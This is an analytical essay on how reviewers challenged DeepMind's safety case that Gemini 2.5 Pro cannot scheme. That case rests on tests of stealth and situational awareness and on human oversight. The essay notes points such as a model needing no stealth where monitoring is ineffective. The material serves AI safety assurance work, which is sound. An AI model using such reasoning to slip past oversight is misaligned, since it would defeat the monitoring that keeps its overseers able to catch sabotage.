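The team began by studying Assurance 2.0. Each member then read DeepMind's paper alone, without a set procedure, and wrote down any doubts. The team then checked the top claim against what other industries expect such a claim to specify. Two members went through every element of the argument, taking one branch each, and criticised each other's work. The team also mapped routes to harm, weighed the test results, and looked for real events that contradicted DeepMind's assumptions. Finally, it wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that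 the original case does not justify its conclusion.

The reviewers were independent of DeepMind but not of the method they were trying out. Bloomfield helped create Assurance 2.0, and Barrett led both this review and the earlier paper with the checklist. They report that the method enabled them to find important concerns, which may well be true, but they had an interest in the method succeeding.

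They also had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the top claim before the project and could comment on a draft near the end. Reviewers of Anthropic's risk reports have had much more contact with the company. When METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed a report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic supplied the unredacted text, answered more than two dozen questions and sent a revised version, which METR also reviewed. Access did not make METR lenient, and its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that a different report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Such reviews are still optional. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust with the power to request an external review of Anthropic's August report had not done so.

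The DeepMind review also came late. It appeared about a year after the safety case, which DeepMind meant to cover the model's immediate successors for four months.

### Twenty doubts, sorted by type

The reviewers listed 20 doubts, ten of which DeepMind had already raised against its own argument. They labelled each doubt by the claim it challenges. The table instead sorts the doubts into the three types of defeater, with a fourth row for claims that are unclear or too broad. The numbers in brackets are the doubts that DeepMind had already noted.

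| Type of doubt | Top claim | Harm requires both abilities | The model lacks at least one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | 0 | 4 (0) | 0 | 4 (0) |
| Undercutting | 0 | 3 (3) | 7 (4) | 10 (7) |
| Undermining | 0 | 4 (2) | 1 (1) | 5 (3) |
| Claim unclear or too broad | 1 (0) | 0 | 0 | 1 (0) |
| Total | 1 (0) | 11 (5) | 8 (5) | 20 (10) |

One rebutting doubt is that a model might cause severe harm with only one of the two abilities. A typical undercutting doubt is that the tests may be too hard or too specific, so a model's failure on them is weak evidence of what it could do in real use. One undermining doubt is that the human scores used for comparison are few and noisy.

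Other people would sort some of these doubts differently. Three of them concern ways AI differs from human employees that matter for oversight. They count as undercutting here because DeepMind reasons by analogy from people to AI, but they are also reasons to think the claim about stealth is false. Moving them to the rebutting row would bring it to seven doubts, three of which DeepMind had noted. The table is therefore only weak evidence that developers overlook rebutting doubts in particular.

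The totals are also slightly too high. Two of the entries are the same doubt about test results, entered once for each ability. One of the ten doubts counted as new is that DeepMind set a pass mark arbitrarily, but the reviewers mention elsewhere that DeepMind had itself called its thresholds "somewhat arbitrary". That leaves at most nine new doubts, which is still a respectable number for an argument whose authors had already criticised it in public.

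### The empty cells

Six of the 12 cells are empty. For three of them, the reviewers had found a suitable doubt by other means and left it off the list.

The reviewers listed no rebutting doubt against the claim that the model lacks at least one ability, although one of the counter-cases includes the point that two of the five stealth tests are weak evidence against DeepMind's claim. They also listed no doubts about unclear wording in either branch, although a separate check of the argument's format showed that DeepMind had not precisely defined "top human-level stealth" or "basic situational awareness". If the reviewers had sorted their doubts by type, they might have noticed the gaps and added the missing doubts. This is modest support for the three types, since a reviewer can use them to check a list even if they are little help in writing one.

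The gaps under the top claim are less surprising, because no evidence attaches directly to that claim and the reviewers did not try to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro would cause severe harm.

The argument has at least 14 claims, and three have no doubts listed beside them. Those three are harder to interpret, because the reviewers say they considered every element but did not write "none found" where they had nothing to report. The numbering of the doubts also skips two labels, and a reader can't tell whether the reviewers withdrew two doubts, merged them with others or miscounted. Following Pumfrey's rule against leaving blanks in a worksheet would have settled both questions.

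### Doubts that fit no type

The only entry in the bottom row is that the top claim is too broad. It covers any severe harm from a misaligned model, but the argument deals only with harm through scheming. The obvious fix is to narrow the claim, although the doubt could also be classed as undercutting, because a model that can't scheme might still cause harm in some other way. The reviewers recommend either narrowing the claim or adding arguments to cover the other routes to harm.

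Some doubts that never reached the list are harder to classify because they are not objections to any clearly stated premise, inference or claim. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on releasing Gemini 2.5 or had published it as exploratory research, and they came up with 14 possible purposes. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. DeepMind's paper did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers chose their own threshold, a single incident with losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

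The reviewers found these problems by checking whether the top claim specified what it should, including its purpose, the system it covers, the surroundings and how long it remains valid. These items form a prompt list drawn from experience in other industries. The review therefore doesn't cleanly compare challengers with lists, because the challengers used lists themselves.

### What the other searches added

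One of DeepMind's premises is that people under default oversight cannot cause severe harm. When the reviewers went through every element of the safety case, they recorded only that DeepMind had assumed this without providing evidence. When they looked for counter-examples, they found a much better objection. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, causing estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone.

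Their other main example is weaker. Knight Capital, a trading firm, lost more than $460 million in 2012 after deploying faulty code, but that is less than half of the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm. DeepMind could also reply that both events were accidents, while its argument concerns deliberate sabotage. But the premise as written isn't limited to sabotage, so the CrowdStrike example does count against it.

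Weighing the evidence also showed that nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness are variations on a single puzzle, in which the model has to notice that it can't finish a task without changing a configuration file. The reviewers estimated that the eleven amount to only about three distinct tests. The two people who weighed the evidence found the exercise valuable because it made them look at the evidence from different angles, but said that the resulting ratings were not directly useful.

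One counter-case is that testing a product can never be enough by itself, because the company also needs competent staff, control over changes and someone with the authority to stop a release. For example, test results for one version of a model may not hold for the next unless somebody manages the changes between them. DeepMind's argument does not cover any of this. Bloomfield and Rushby had worried that an independent counter-case might raise irrelevant doubts because its structure would be so different. Here the different structure helped, since no claim in DeepMind's diagram would have prompted a reviewer to ask about staff or management.

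### Four doubts from the first reading

At the end of the project, the reviewers returned to the doubts they had written down at the start. They identified four significant ones that the structured review had not developed:

- The case is about whether the model can scheme and not whether it is inclined to.
- It treats the ability to scheme as all or nothing, though a model might have part of it.
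- A model doesn't need stealth if nobody is monitoring it effectively.
- DeepMind calls the case an inability argument, but its reliance on human oversight makes it look like a control argument.

Most of these doubts are about the kind of argument DeepMind chose. Someone who examines one claim at a time may never raise them, because each claim can look reasonable within the argument.

Little was lost by dropping the doubt about ignoring the model's inclinations, because DeepMind assumes the worst about them, which makes the case more cautious. The reviewers partly developed the doubt about all-or-nothing abilities, in an appendix on how to model the system, which explains that situational awareness is a matter of degree. The confusion between inability and control matters more. If the argument depends on DeepMind's oversight, it gives no assurance to a customer who uses the same model without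 that oversight.

### Free reading or a structured search?

The reviewers say that many of the problems they later worked out in detail were already evident from the first reading, at least once they pooled their notes. They also say that if they had been in close contact with DeepMind, they could have quickly rejected the case on grounds they found very early and asked for the missing information. This suggests that six people reading freely took only a small part of the four person-months to find much of what a decision-maker would have needed.

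The free reading was partly guided, because the team had finished studying Assurance 2.0 the week before and had a fresh idea of what a good safety case contains. The team has not published its first notes, and the final list does not record where each doubt came from, so nobody else can count how many of the 20 came from that first reading. The structured search also had the advantage of coming second. A fair comparison would need two similar teams with equal time and no sight of each other's notes, one reading freely and the other working through the argument element by element.

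The review shows that people who check every element in turn can lose doubts they already had. This is a good reason to write down first impressions and return to them at the end, which takes very little time. Some problems also show up only in dull, detailed work. A fast reader, for example, could easily mistake eleven tests for eleven separate pieces of evidence.

According to the reviewers, people with more experience of AI, AI testing and safety assurance clearly tended to spot problems more readily on first reading. The reviewers give no figures, and with six people the pattern could be partly chance. In one of Suokas's studies of hazard analysis, however, the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards. Experience of the subject and experience of the method may have different effects, but a team of six is too small to separate them.

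The reviewers recommend that each person make an individual assessment before the group discussion, to avoid group-think. They also recommend that reviewers judge where an argument is weakest before reading the developer's opinion. They could not fully do this themselves, because the paper they were reviewing included DeepMind's own doubts. The ten doubts that both sides raised were therefore not found independently, so their number can't be used to estimate how many doubts both sides missed. The two people who went through the argument didn't produce independent lists either, because each began with a different branch.

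### A second list, four months later

In August 2026, some of the same people published another list of doubts about much the same argument. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) imagine a company called RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people. The company wants to use a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 and hopes to reuse DeepMind's safety case as part of its own.

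The team collected doubts in four ways. They checked whether the argument was logically valid and sound, took over doubts that others had raised about DeepMind's case, brainstormed, and noted problems that came up as they drafted the new case under Assurance 2.0's rules. Those rules required a sideclaim that situational awareness consists of exactly three components. Writing this down showed the team that nobody had given any evidence that the three were complete.

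The resulting table has 18 doubts, 11 about the inability argument, four about RobotCorp's controls and three about the overall structure. It fills some of the gaps in the April list. It includes the vague definition of "basic situational awareness" and a doubt about the claim that the model lacks at least one ability, which was one of the claims with no entry in April. Both halves of that claim rest on the same kind of test, so a single flaw in the method could defeat both.

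However, most of the table concerns the inability argument, which the team expected to delete from the next version of the case. That argument probably takes up so much of the table because others had already criticised it extensively. The table makes the newer parts of the case look less thoroughly challenged than they were. In the full case, each of the five controls on the agent's code has a doubt attached, but only one of those doubts has its own row in the table. A separate table lists ten doubts about oversight. Someone who read only the main table would miss many of these doubts and would not learn which of the four methods had produced each row.

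The team found more doubts by methods outside its original search. It looked for simplifications that were untrue but close enough to the truth to be useful. It tested four candidates from DeepMind's case, and none qualified. Three became doubts, and RobotCorp's new controls had already replaced the fourth.

The team also compared the case with guidance on human insiders from the UK's National Protective Security Authority. The guidance lists three things that come before harmful behaviour: capability, opportunity and motivation. RobotCorp's case covers the first two but has little on motivation. The April reviewers had noted and dropped a similar doubt about the model's inclinations. The comparison also showed that the case pays little attention to leaks of commercial secrets. Neither point is in the table of 18, and the team did not have time to pursue them. A list from another field therefore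 raised points that a logical check and a brainstorm had not brought into the table, which counts against the view that challengers make lists unnecessary.

### A HAZOP for safety cases

The August paper also proposes something close to a HAZOP of a safety case. The decision-maker would apply a fixed set of guidewords to each claim, piece of evidence, assumption and simplification. A worked version of the test for RobotCorp's description of its system uses six guidewords (NO, PARTIAL, WRONG LEVEL, DEFERRED, ASSUMED and AS-IF) and allows 90 minutes without help from a computer.

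Barrett and colleagues do not define the guidewords, but several seem to suit DeepMind's argument. PARTIAL suggests that a model might be partly able to scheme, which is one of the four doubts that the structured review left undeveloped. ASSUMED fits the unsupported premise about oversight. AS-IF fits the treatment of a model as if it were an employee, and WRONG LEVEL fits the complaint that DeepMind mainly tested the model alone instead of the whole system around it. As with the T2 cooling pipe, matching a guideword to a known doubt is much easier than using one to find a new doubt. Six guidewords for 14 claims would make 84 cells, or about a minute each, before the reviewer reached any of the evidence.

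The pass mark is at least two doubts that an expert judges to be new and credible. A good reviewer would fail if the authors had already found nearly everything. Another proposed test avoids this problem by having an expert hide two or three errors in a plausible analysis of the system. The decision-maker has to find them all without being told how many there are. The team designed both tests but has not yet run either.
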